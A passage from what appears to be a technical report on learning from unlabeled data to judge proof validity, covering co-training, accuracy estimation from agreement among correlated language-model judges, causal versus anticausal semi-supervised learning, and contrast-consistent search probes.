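4. Train a classifier to find which second views have the higher pass rate. If 400 proofs had the same second view, their pass rate would have a standard error of about 0.02, so a cutoff at 20% would label them correctly about 98% of the time. Real proofs rarely match exactly, but a linear classifier can pool evidence from similar ones.
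5. Use the new classifier's verdicts as labels for the first view, and train a better classifier there.

In general, let $p$ be the share of proofs that are valid, $c$ the share that the predictor passes, and $q$ the share of passed proofs that are valid. The error rates on valid and flawed proofs then add up to

$$1-\frac{c\,(q-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

In the example, the sum is 0.92. Blum and Mitchell prove that learning is possible whenever the sum is below 1, which only requires $q>p$, as long as the second view's classifiers can be learned from randomly mislabeled data. A weaker predictor requires more unlabeled proofs but doesn't limit the final accuracy.

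The weak predictor also lets us tell the true labeling from its reverse. Without it, four labelings fit the unlabeled data: the true one, its reverse, and the two that give every proof the same label.

Blum and Mitchell trained classifiers to identify course pages, using 12 labeled web pages and several hundred unlabeled ones. Co-training cut the error of a classifier combining both views from 11.1% to 5.0%. Always answering "not a course page" would have given an error of 22%. The experiment used one dataset with five random splits. They also admit that their theorem makes independence look less plausible, because an assumption that rules out nearly every labeling is very strong.

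For the proofs, step 3 is where the method would probably fail. If the weak predictor tends to pass polished proofs, and polish is visible in both views, the second classifier will learn to recognize polish. Repeating the procedure would then make both classifiers better at recognizing it. (Later work replaces independence with a weaker condition called expansion.)

### Compatibility between a classifier and the inputs

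Balcan and Blum, in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, treat co-training as one case of a more general idea. The group chooses a score χ(f, x) between 0 and 1 for how well a classifier f suits an input x. The average score over P(X) is the classifier's compatibility, and the shortfall from 1 is its unlabeled error rate:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{unl}}(f)=1-E[\chi(f,X)].$$

In co-training, a pair of classifiers, one for each view, can be scored by the share of cases on which they disagree. Under the low-density assumption, the score could be the share of inputs close to a classifier's decision boundary. Researchers can estimate either share without labels and discard classifiers for which it is high.

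Let $C$ be the set of candidate classifiers and $C(\varepsilon)$ the subset with an unlabeled error rate of at most ε. If some classifier in $C$ is both perfectly accurate and perfectly compatible, then

$$m=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln|C|+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad n=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln|C(\varepsilon)|+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)$$

unlabeled and labeled cases are enough for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ candidates, and set ε = δ = 0.05. The standard bound without unlabeled data asks for about 1,450 labels. If only ten candidates are compatible, 1,460 unlabeled proofs and 120 labels are enough. Balcan and Blum also show that for linear classifiers and two views that are independent given the label, a single labeled example is enough to reach any desired accuracy.

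Ben-David and colleagues object that this approach cannot verify the compatibility it assumes. If the assumption is false, the group may have discarded every good classifier. They prove that if the true labeling is a discarded candidate that differs from every surviving one on more than 5% of the inputs, the error stays above 5% however many labels the group collects. Two classifiers that both detect polish would agree perfectly and survive, while a pair that tracked validity but occasionally disagreed might not.

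Balcan and Blum's partial answer is to rank the candidates once by compatibility and once by a default order that ignores the unlabeled data, then merge the lists by alternating between them. By their bound, this requires at most about $1/\varepsilon$ more labels than using the better list alone, or 20 labels at ε = 0.05. If the group can buy enough labels to learn from the default list, these few extra labels protect it against a poor compatibility ranking. A group with few or no labels can't use this method.

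### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement can also be used to measure accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which several observers report the same fact and nobody knows the true answer. Their method guesses the true answers, estimates each observer's error rates from the guesses, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats.

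With three judges, the simplest version needs only algebra. A judge here is anything that calls a proof valid or flawed. Assume that the judges' errors are independent given the label, and that each judge is equally accurate on valid and flawed proofs. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of judge $i$. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$A_{ij}=a_i a_j+(1-a_i)(1-a_j).$$

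Now let $e_i=2a_i-1$, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect judge, and let $u_{ij}=2A_{ij}-1$. The equation becomes

$$u_{ij}=e_i e_j.$$

There is one such equation for each of the three pairs. Multiplying the two that contain judge 1 and dividing by the third leaves $e_1^2$, so

$$e_1=\sqrt{\frac{u_{12}\,u_{13}}{u_{23}}}.$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the proofs, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then the values of $u$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and

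$$e_1=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}}=0.8,$$

which gives judge 1 an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. With 10,000 unlabeled proofs, the standard error of the 90% figure is about 0.8 percentage points. If half of the proofs are valid and all three judges pass a proof, it is valid with probability 98.8%.

The square root also has a negative solution, which gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. These fit the agreement rates equally well, so this is the sign ambiguity again. Assuming that every judge is more than 50% accurate rules out this solution, and Platanios (2015) notes that it is enough to assume this of most judges.

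The agreement rate between two judges is not enough to determine their accuracies. A rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%. If judges may be more accurate on valid proofs than on flawed ones, three judges are still enough in general, but estimating their accuracies requires the frequencies of all eight patterns of verdicts. These frequencies provide seven independent numbers, which matches the seven unknowns: two error rates per judge and the share of valid proofs.

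*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) estimated accuracies to within a few percent of their true values on two real datasets. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extended the idea from counting errors to the smoother losses used in training. Its method requires three views that are independent given the label, but the new data don't have to resemble the training data. The number of unlabeled cases required doesn't depend on the dimension of the input, which is a big advantage over searching for clusters among 4,096 activations.

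To test this, Steinhardt and Liang built digit images that satisfied the assumption exactly, each combining the pixels of three randomly chosen pictures of the same digit. They then dimmed parts of the test images, and their estimates of the model's loss stayed accurate as the images became less like the training set.

Steinhardt and Liang recognize that real views are rarely independent given the label alone. For example, people write the digit 4 in different styles, and the style affects every part of the image. The method still works if the views are independent given a finer category, such as the digit and its style together, and each view contains enough information to tell the finer categories apart. For proofs, the finer category might be the type of error. But the judges as a group would have to map each category to "valid" or "flawed," and they would map a category wrongly if they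 all shared a misconception about it.

### Three judges with a shared misconception

Suppose the three judges have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% on most proofs, with independent errors, but a common misconception makes all of them wrong on the other 10%. Their true accuracies fall to 81%, 72% and 63%. But because they always agree on that 10%, they agree more often overall, and the formula's estimates rise to 90%, 83% and 74%.

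In a worse case, the judges track what people believe about a proof instead of whether it is valid. They match human belief 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and belief matches truth 60% of the time. Their agreement rates are the same as in the original example, so the formula again gives 90%, 80% and 70%, which correctly meas
how well the judges detect belief.

| Situation | True accuracies | Estimated accuracies | Flawed proofs among those all three pass (estimated) | Flawed proofs among those all three pass (true) |
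|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Shared mistake on 10% of proofs | 81%, 72%, 63% | 90%, 83%, 74% | 0.8% | 19% |
| All three follow human belief | 58%, 56%, 54% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 1.2% | 40% |

The last two columns assume that half of the proofs are valid and that misconceptions affect valid and flawed proofs equally. Every judge in the table is better than chance, so being better than chance does not protect the group.

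A fourth judge allows a partial check of whether the judges all follow a single hidden label with independent errors. If they do, then $u_{12}u_{34}=u_{13}u_{24}$, because both sides equal $e_1e_2e_3e_4$. The equality fails if judges 1 and 2 follow truth while judges 3 and 4 follow belief. But it holds if all four follow belief, so passing the check is evidence that the judges share one hidden label, which need not be validity.

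### How correlated language models' errors are

Different language models are the most obvious judges to use. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company. They were also more correlated between more accurate models, even those from different companies, so better models may be less independent as judges.

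In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, so models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but voting gave no way to tell which model to trust.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the lost independence. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

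$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above $1/0.391\approx2.6$. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, while independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even with access to the correct answers, the Dawid-Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap. The answers treated as correct were the majority opinions of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may have been right answers. Either way, the correlation makes it harder to estimate accuracy from agreement.

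Reading activations instead of answers doesn't remove the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared the two on 15 open-weight models and five datasets. They measured how often two judges both accept a false claim. If the judges wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens on a share

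$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

of false claims. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent judges would both accept 0.5% of them. A correlation of 0.28 raises that to 2.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues found that the two models in a pair both accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers, and 9.1% when judged by linear probes. They adjusted the models' answers so that both methods called equally many claims true. The probes did better because each was more accurate, having been trained on correct labels. Their errors were no less correlated than those of the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between these probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared false acceptances by only about one percentage point. With another type of probe, shared false acceptances rose slightly.

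The same paper tests Dawid and Skene's method directly. The share of false claims that two judges both accept can't exceed the share that the better judge accepts, so the method's error estimates imply an upper limit on shared mistakes. The true rate of shared mistakes exceeded this limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models on claims about the sentiment of movie reviews, and for 9 of 105 pairs on simple factual statements.

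### Paraphrases, negations and layers

A group with only one model could ask it the same question many times or in different words, but the answers would share the model's training and therefore its misconceptions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed an exercise in which 53 people wrote their own prompts and asked models each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the tests, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every person who tested it. GPT-4.1 is an old model and these questions were hard for it, but on a superhuman task, a model's answers could also agree often and still be wrong often.

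A different kind of check compares a model's answers about a statement and its negation. The group can ask whether a proof is valid and, separately, whether it contains an error. If the model says yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and the group can tell this without a label. Some truth probes learn from this constraint directly. Gorbett and colleagues extend the check to two models. If both models accept a claim and its opposite, they must share an error. After the adjustment for a bias toward "yes," such contradictions accounted for between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset.

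Checking that a model's answers to a statement and its negation are consistent can't catch two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent, and nothing the group can observe would change if the other claim were true. A model that always answers consistently also gives the group only one vote, because its verdict on the negation follows from its verdict on the statement.

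Different layers of one model are unlikely to be independent either. Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, so an early misreading of a proof can affect every later layer. Gorbett and colleagues also compared probes at different depths in nine models. The rate of false acceptances shared by pairs of models was 10.1% three quarters of the way through the layers and 9.9% at the final layer. This gives no evidence that using an earlier layer avoids shared errors, though the comparison is between models and doesn't measure how correlated two layers of the same model are.

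Views from different sources would be more promising. Blum and Mitchell suggest recognizing a person on television from the picture and the sound. For a proof, the group could have one model read the argument while a program searches for counterexamples to the theorem. The two would probably fail for different reasons, but the search only tests whether the theorem is true. A flawed proof can have a true conclusion, so this second view would not be sufficient to judge the proof.

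If the group can get some correct labels, it should use them on proofs that the judges agree about. Suppose experts check 20 randomly chosen proofs that all three judges in the first example passed. If the errors are independent, 1.2% of such proofs are flawed, and the experts would find three or more flawed ones about once in 600 tries. If the judges follow human belief, as in the table's last row, the experts would find at least three 99.6% of the time. If the shared mistake affects 10% of proofs, they would find at least three about 75% of the time. As before, this check works only if the experts don't share the misconception.

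## Causal direction between truth and activations

Causal direction matters even when the group has only one view of each proof, because it affects whether P(X) should carry any information about the labeling rule. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines X as a cause of Y if intervening to set X to different values would change the distribution of Y. In the paper's example, the activity of two genes correlates equally strongly with a trait. Switching off gene A lowers the trait because gene A is one of its causes, but switching off gene B changes nothing because gene B and the trait only share a common cause.

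### The independent mechanisms principle

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that unlabeled data can help to predict a cause from its effects (anticausal learning) but not an effect from its causes (causal learning). Their argument has four steps:

1. One of the two variables causes the other, and no hidden variable causes both. The cause C has a distribution P(C), and a mechanism P(E|C) turns each cause into an effect E.
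2. P(C) and P(E|C) carry no information about each other. This is the independent mechanisms principle.
3. If X causes Y, then P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y|X) is the mechanism. Unlabeled inputs improve only the estimate of P(X), so they can't improve the estimate of the labeling rule.
4. If Y causes X, the principle applies to P(Y) and P(X|Y) instead. P(X) and P(Y|X) both depend on that pair, so P(X) may carry information about the labeling rule.

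The dependence in the last step comes from the rules of probability:

$$P(X)=\sum_y P(y)\,P(X\mid y),\qquad P(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)}{P(X)}.$$

"Independent" here means that knowing exactly how often each cause occurs doesn't help you work out what the causes do. Cause and effect can still be correlated. This independence leads to the same conclusion as the Bayesian argument from separate parameters, but it also gives a reason to expect the parameters to be separate.

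Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the causal direction with gene splicing, in which a cell cuts up its working copy of a gene and joins some of the pieces. A program can predict the cuts from the DNA sequence. Sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing mechanism probably stays much the same whatever sequence it receives. A large collection of sequences with no record of the cuts would therefore show nothing about how the mechanism works.

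Handwritten digits are their anticausal example. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image. Images of 7s resemble each other because they share this cause, so unlabeled images can reveal them as a group. The two Gaussian clouds are also anticausal if validity determines which cloud a proof's activations come from.

### A dial and a lamp

Schölkopf and colleagues proved no theorems, but *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2015) gave a proof for a simple case in which the cause determines the effect exactly and both take values from 0 to 1.

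Suppose the cause is a dial's setting and the effect is a lamp's brightness. Brightness rises from 0 to 0.2 over the lower half of the dial and from 0.2 to 1 over the upper half. If people use all settings equally often, half of the brightness readings fall between 0 and 0.2, so their density is 2.5 in that range and 0.625 above it.

To recover the dial setting from the brightness, a learner needs the reverse curve. Its slope is 2.5 below a brightness of 0.2 and 0.625 above it, which equals the density of the readings at each brightness. So the learner could draw the whole curve from unlabeled brightness readings. Unlabeled dial settings would not help the learner predict brightness from the dial setting, because their distribution would be the same whatever lamp was attached.

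The match is exact only because people use all settings equally often. In general, let $g$ be the function from cause to effect, with slope $g'$, and let $p$ be the density of the cause. Janzing and Schölkopf express the independence of cause and mechanism as zero covariance between the slope and the density:

$$\int_0^1 g'(c)\,p(c)\,dc=1.$$

They prove that the slope of the reverse curve then covaries positively with the density of the effect, unless $g$ is a straight line.

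Their learner predicts one value at a time and then sees the right answer. The ordinary version draws straight lines between the points it has seen. The semi-supervised version bends those lines to be steeper where inputs are dense, with a strength $s$. If $f$ is the curve to be learned and $p_X$ the density of the inputs, the total loss over an unlimited number of predictions is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f')-2s\,\mathrm{Cov}(f',p_X)+s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_X).$$

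The loss is a squared error that counts mistakes more heavily near points the learner has already seen. The covariance is zero in the causal direction, so any bending increases the loss, but it is positive in the anticausal direction, so a small amount of bending always reduces the loss.

Now suppose people use the first and third quarters of the dial three times as often as the other two. Predicting the setting from the brightness has a total loss of 0.56 with straight lines and 0.23 with the best amount of bending, $s = 0.59$. Predicting the brightness from the setting has a loss of 0.36 with straight lines and 0.38 with $s = 0.3$.

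But the learner can't find the best $s$ from unlabeled data. Brightness readings may cluster in one range because the lamp responds weakly there or because people prefer those settings, and the readings alone fit both explanations. Janzing and Schölkopf suggest choosing the value of $s$ that would have worked best on the labeled points so far. Their theorem also covers only the total over infinitely many predictions, so it gives no guarantee for any particular number of labels.

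### Evidence from published datasets

To test their hypothesis, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted datasets from three earlier comparisons by causal direction. One comparison covered eight classification datasets, and they judged one of these causal. Another applied self-training to 26 datasets, and they judged three of these causal. Unlabeled data did not significantly help on any of the four causal datasets, but it helped on most of the others in the smaller comparison and on several in the larger one.

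The remaining comparison covered 31 regression datasets, where the target is a number. Before analyzing the results, the researchers judged seven to be anticausal and nine to be causal. Unlabeled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) but had no detectable benefit on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the lowest p-value this two-sided test can give. If help and harm were equally likely, all seven results would go the same way with probability 2/128. The result on the causal datasets is weaker evidence, because a test on nine datasets could easily miss a modest benefit. Schölkopf and colleagues also didn't test whether the two groups of datasets differed.

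The categories are subjective. A classification dataset counted as anticausal if even one feature was an effect of the label, or if it had a hidden common cause. The category therefore combines several causal structures, so success on its datasets doesn't show that the label causes the inputs.

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) extends the test to language. The direction depends on which part of the data existed first and whether someone then produced the other part from it. A summary is written after its article, so summarization is causal. A reviewer's opinion comes before the review, so predicting sentiment is anticausal. Question answering can be either, depending on how the dataset was made. In one well-known dataset, annotators chose a passage and wrote a question about it, which makes the answer the cause. In another, the questions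 were search queries and the answers came later.

Jin and colleagues found that, among published results, unlabeled data improved performance by an average of 0.04 points on 55 causal tasks and 1.70 points on 50 anticausal ones (p = 0.011). The causal results had a standard deviation of 4.23 points, so unlabeled data helped considerably on some of those tasks and hurt on others. They warn of possible selection bias, and uneven research effort could have exaggerated the difference.

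They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then added noise to the version they had chosen as the effect. Extra unlabeled text raised scores for predicting the cause by 38 points on a 100-point scale, but scores for predicting the effect by only 2 to 4. The models predicting the cause started at about 8 points and those predicting the effect at 17 to 19, so the models predicting the cause had somewhat more room to improve, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

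Two tasks from the work on label-free elicitation are anticausal by this rule, because a blogger's gender precedes the blog post and a reviewer's opinion precedes the movie review. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that label-free elicitation will work on proofs, where a referee's verdict comes after the text.

### Objections to the premises

The independent mechanisms principle is a hypothesis about how the world usually works, and it can fail. Jin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who adjusts questions to suit the student who will answer them, so the questions carry information about how the student answers. Biologists may also place the boundary between two species where they see a gap between specimens. The labeling rule then follows the clusters, even though the specimen comes before the label.

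Jin and colleagues looked for independence in language by measuring how far they could compress translated text. If the principle holds, describing the original and then the translation should take fewer bits than the reverse order. This was true for five of six datasets. For Spanish translations of English originals, describing the original first took 2,080 kilobits, and the reverse order took 2,427. The exception was English translations of French originals, where describing the original first took 759 kilobits and the reverse order took 703. They had no reliable way to test whether such differences were statistically significant.

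A learner who believes that the causes and the mechanism are dependent can always build that dependence into a prior. Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, show that unlabeled causes can change beliefs about the mechanism only through a dependence already in the prior. In their example, a learner assumes a correlation of 0.75 between the average cause and the average amount the mechanism adds. After the learner sees infinitely many unlabeled causes with an average of 1, its best guess for the average amount the mechanism adds moves from 0 to 0.75, even though it has observed no effects. Nothing in the data supports this guess, and Geiger and Kern find that such a prior can slow later learning from labels.

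For practical use, the argument's weakest point is that it establishes only that unlabeled data may help in the anticausal case. *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) shows that the excess risk in anticausal learning typically falls as $1/m$ with $m$ unlabeled cases, but it assumes that the learner knows the parametric form of the distributions. Knowing that the link is anticausal doesn't reveal that form or guarantee a gap between the labels. For example, the earlier mixture is consistent with an anticausal link, yet its best threshold lay at the densest point. Even when the form is known, the sign ambiguity remains.

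The group also can't determine the causal direction from its data alone. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) points out that a linear model can describe the same data in either direction. The group can sometimes identify the direction by making stronger assumptions, such as that the effect is a nonlinear function of the cause plus independent noise. Otherwise, it has to argue for a direction based on how its data arose.

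### When inputs include both causes and effects

Many real problems combine both directions. A doctor predicts a disease from risk factors, which are possible causes ($X_C$), and from symptoms, which are effects ($X_E$). *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) extends the principle to this case. The distribution of risk factors, $P(X_C)$, then contains no information about the disease, and all the useful information in the unlabeled data is in $P(X_E\mid X_C)$, the distribution of symptoms among patients with the same risk factors.

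Under their conditional cluster assumption, patients therefore share a label if they belong to the same cluster of $X_E$ given $X_C$. In a simplified version of their example, a symptom score is half the risk score in healthy patients and minus half in sick ones, and most risk scores are near 4 or −4. A healthy patient with risk and symptom scores of (4, 2) is then closer to a sick patient at (4, −2) than to a healthy one at (−4, −2). Ordinary clustering would group the first two together and misclassify about half of all patients. A method that looks for two relationships between risk and symptoms could separate healthy patients from sick ones.

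The group could use this idea to deal with clusters that follow topic. It can observe the topic of every proof, so it could look for clusters within the number theory proofs and the topology proofs separately. The difference between the two subjects would then no longer affect the clusters.

One method based on the assumption, conditional self-learning, fits a separate relationship for each label. It then labels the unlabeled case that fits best, refits, and repeats. On three synthetic and two medical datasets, with 10 or 20 labels and 200 unlabeled cases, it was the only method that beat ordinary logistic regression every time. On heart disease, it raised accuracy from 52.6% to 71.9%, but a transductive support vector machine that ignored causal structure reached 74.6%. On diabetes, conditional self-learning scored 65.9%, while a causal model trained only on the labeled cases scored 66.9%.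 The improvement over logistic regression (62.6%) may therefore have come from the causal model rather than the unlabeled cases.

In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) cover a wider range of causal graphs, which include causes of the label, its effects, and other causes of those effects. They conclude that unlabeled data could help except when all the features are causes of the label. Their method learns the causal mechanisms separately or jointly, generates artificial labeled cases, and trains a classifier on them.

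They tested it with 40 training labels and 10,000 unlabeled cases. When some features caused the label and the label caused others, the joint version raised accuracy by 16.2 percentage points from a baseline of 74.9%. Labeling all the unlabeled cases would have raised it by 22.2 points. Gains on two real datasets were at most about 2 points. In the synthetic tests, they gave the method the correct causal graph, which a group with real data would have to work out.

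### Possible graphs for truth and activations

None of these papers applies the principle to a language model's activations, so the analysis below is by analogy, and no theorem or experiment supports it. At least four causal graphs could relate truth to activations, and several could hold at once.

| Causal graph | What P(X) could reveal |
|---|---|
| Facts → people's writing → model's weights → activations | Which claims people's writing supports |
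| Text and world → truth label; text → activations | Which kinds of text the collection contains |
| Text → model's inference → belief → activations | What the model believes, up to sign |
| Human belief → text → activations; human belief → weak labels | What people believe, with weak labels that agree |

Facts can affect a model's activations through what people write. Cats are mammals, so people write that they are, and training on their writing shapes the model's weights. The model may then process "Cats are mammals" differently from "Cats are reptiles." If the facts had been different, the writing, weights and activations would have been different too. The activations for unlabeled statements could therefore form two groups, one for statements that human writing supports and one for statements it contradicts. But a popular misconception would be in the supported group. Changes in the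 facts after training also wouldn't affect the weights.

A different causal graph describes how a statement gets its label. The truth of "The bridge is open" depends on the words and on the bridge, while the validity of a proof depends only on its text, because the rules of logic are fixed. Since the text also produces the activations, it is a common cause of the activations and the label. Schölkopf and colleagues group such cases with anticausal ones, because P(X) may be informative about P(Y|X).

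Whether a model's activations are connected to the validity of a text depends on the model's training. In a model with random weights, the function from text to activations would have no particular connection to logic. Clusters of activations would reflect clusters of text, such as topic or length, and the collection would provide no reason to link them to validity. Training on what mathematicians write can create that connection, because the function from text to activations then depends on the rule for labeling text. Label-free elicitation needs this dependence, which violates the independent mechanisms principle.

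Some test sets have a different causal graph from the problem they are supposed to represent. If a researcher first decides to write a false statement and then thinks of one, the label causes the text. The researcher's habits, such as using "not" more often in false statements, may then distinguish the two labels. The people who wrote the 10,000 proofs were presumably all trying to write valid ones, so their text would contain no such clue.

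Recovering the model's own belief about a proof can also be an anticausal problem. While reading, the model may detect a gap and represent the proof as flawed, and that belief then affects the activations at the end of the text. P(X) could contain one cluster for each belief, but only if each belief shifts the activations in a similar way across many proofs. A model could instead detect a wrong sign in one line without representing anything about the proof as a whole.

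Human belief can cause both the text and the weak labels. Suppose mathematicians generally trust a method. Authors use it confidently in their proofs, and the students who mark those proofs accept it. A probe might then find a cluster of confident proofs that agrees closely with the students' marks, even if the method has a flaw.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which an effect is a noisy copy of the label. Unlabeled data is then nearly as good as labeled data, because learning to predict the copy requires learning to predict the label. Weak labels are supposed to be noisy copies of the true label. If they are noisy copies of human belief instead, the same procedure learns to predict human belief.

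### When no author knew the answer

These graphs suggest a limit on what the group can recover. If no author knew whether a proof was valid, the model could not have learned the answer from human writing. The answer could reach the activations only through the model's own inference, so P(X) could reveal only what the model believes. If the model is right about 80% of the proofs, a perfect reading of its beliefs would also be 80% accurate, and more unlabeled proofs wouldn't change that.

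This would still be useful. If the supervisors are right about 60% of the proofs, the model's belief is much more accurate than theirs. The model may also combine facts from many authors, none of whom had enough information to answer the question. Combining facts this way counts as inference, so it doesn't contradict the conclusion.

Surface clues are an exception, because they can carry some information about truth into the activations without anyone's belief. An author who is struggling may write a longer or vaguer proof without knowing that it is flawed. Suppose half of the proofs are short, and 70% of the short ones but only 40% of the long ones are valid. Calling every short proof valid and every long one flawed would be right 65% of the time, although nobody had inferred anything about validity. The activations surely contain information about length, but a probe that relied on such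 clues would fail on the polished, flawed proofs that the group most wants to catch.

The text of a proof determines its validity, so if the activations preserved the whole text, they would also determine its validity. Given labels, a sufficiently flexible probe might then learn to detect errors that the model never noticed. Unlabeled data would not be enough, because if neither the proofs' writers nor the model had worked out validity, nothing in P(X) would single it out from the other functions of the text that a probe could compute. The limit therefore applies to unlabeled data, not to everything a probe could learn from the activations.

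The group could test this with theorems that appeared after the model's training. It would need Lean translations of the proofs to get the true labels. It would ask the model about each proof many times and select the proofs the model always got wrong. If a label-free probe detects what the model believes, it should give the same wrong answer on most of them. If the probe were right on well over half, either truth would have affected the activations other than through the model's belief, or the model's answers would not have matched its belief. Surface clues could also make the probe right that often, so the group would have to match valid and flawed proofs for length and style.

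### Other causes of the same activations

An anticausal link between belief and activations would not be enough to find the belief. A person's intention to write a 7 helps cause the handwritten image, but so do the pen and the person's handwriting. Under the principle, unlabeled images could reveal any of these causes, but the principle does not determine which one a clustering method will find.

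Activations have many causes, including topic, length, format and tone. Suppose the centers of two equally common topics each lie 3 from their midpoint, while the centers of valid and flawed proofs each lie 0.5 from theirs, along an unrelated direction. Topic then adds a variance of 9 along its direction, and validity adds 0.25 along its own. The direction of greatest variance will therefore be the one that separates the topics.

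Conditioning on topic, as von Kügelgen and colleagues' assumption suggests, would remove this particular cause. Contrast pairs do something similar. The same proof appears in both members of a pair, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what the two have in common, including topic and length. What remains includes anything that distinguishes the answer "valid" from the answer "flawed." The model's belief does this, but so does what people would say about the proof, and so did the fictional character's opinion in the movie review experiment. (Later work proves that a probe can satisfy a common training objective with features unrelated to truth.)

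Interventions can separate some causes that unlabeled data can't. The group could take a short proof it knows to be valid and make it invalid by changing one sign, leaving the style alone. It could also rewrite the original proof in clumsy prose without changing the argument. A direction that tracks validity should respond to the changed sign and not to the prose. If it responds only to the prose, it tracks how polished the writing is.

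Each edit amounts to a label, because the group has to know whether the edited proof is valid. This limits the test to proofs and errors the group understands. Changing a sign where any referee would notice also changes human belief and, if the model detects the error, the model's belief, so the test can't separate the effect of truth from the effects of these beliefs.

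## Truth probes trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks, without using labels, for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues based it on the fact that "this proof is valid" and "this proof is flawed" can't both be true, which we can know without checking the proof. CCS is a good test case for the theory because its steps depend on assumptions much like the theory's own about views, sparse boundaries and class balance.

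### How contrast-consistent search works

To apply it, the group would take these steps:

1. Write each proof twice, once followed by "valid" and once by "flawed," and record the activations $x^+$ and $x^-$.
2. Subtract the average of all the $x^+$ from each $x^+$, and do the same for the $x^-$. Otherwise the biggest difference between them would be the added word.
3. Set up a linear probe with weights θ and a constant $b$, and convert its score into a probability, $p(x)=1/(1+e^{-(\theta\cdot x+b)})$.
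4. Adjust θ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

5. For each proof, average $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, and split the proofs at 0.5.
6. Decide which side of the split means "valid."

The squared difference is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The other part is the confidence term, which is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. For three proofs, the loss might look like this:

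| Proof | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The average loss is 0.46. The probabilities for proof 2 are perfectly consistent but uninformative, and only the confidence term penalizes this lack of information. For proof 3, the probe rates both statements as probably true, so both terms are large.

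Swapping the two probabilities for proof 1 would leave its loss at 0.01, so settling step 6 takes more information, such as a few correct labels. Burns and colleagues also describe a way to settle it, in principle, without labels. If two proofs fall on opposite sides of the split, the statement that both are valid must be false, so whichever side that statement falls on is the false side. This breaks the symmetry because exchanging true and false turns "and" into "or." The method works only if the probe handles compound statements as well as simple ones.

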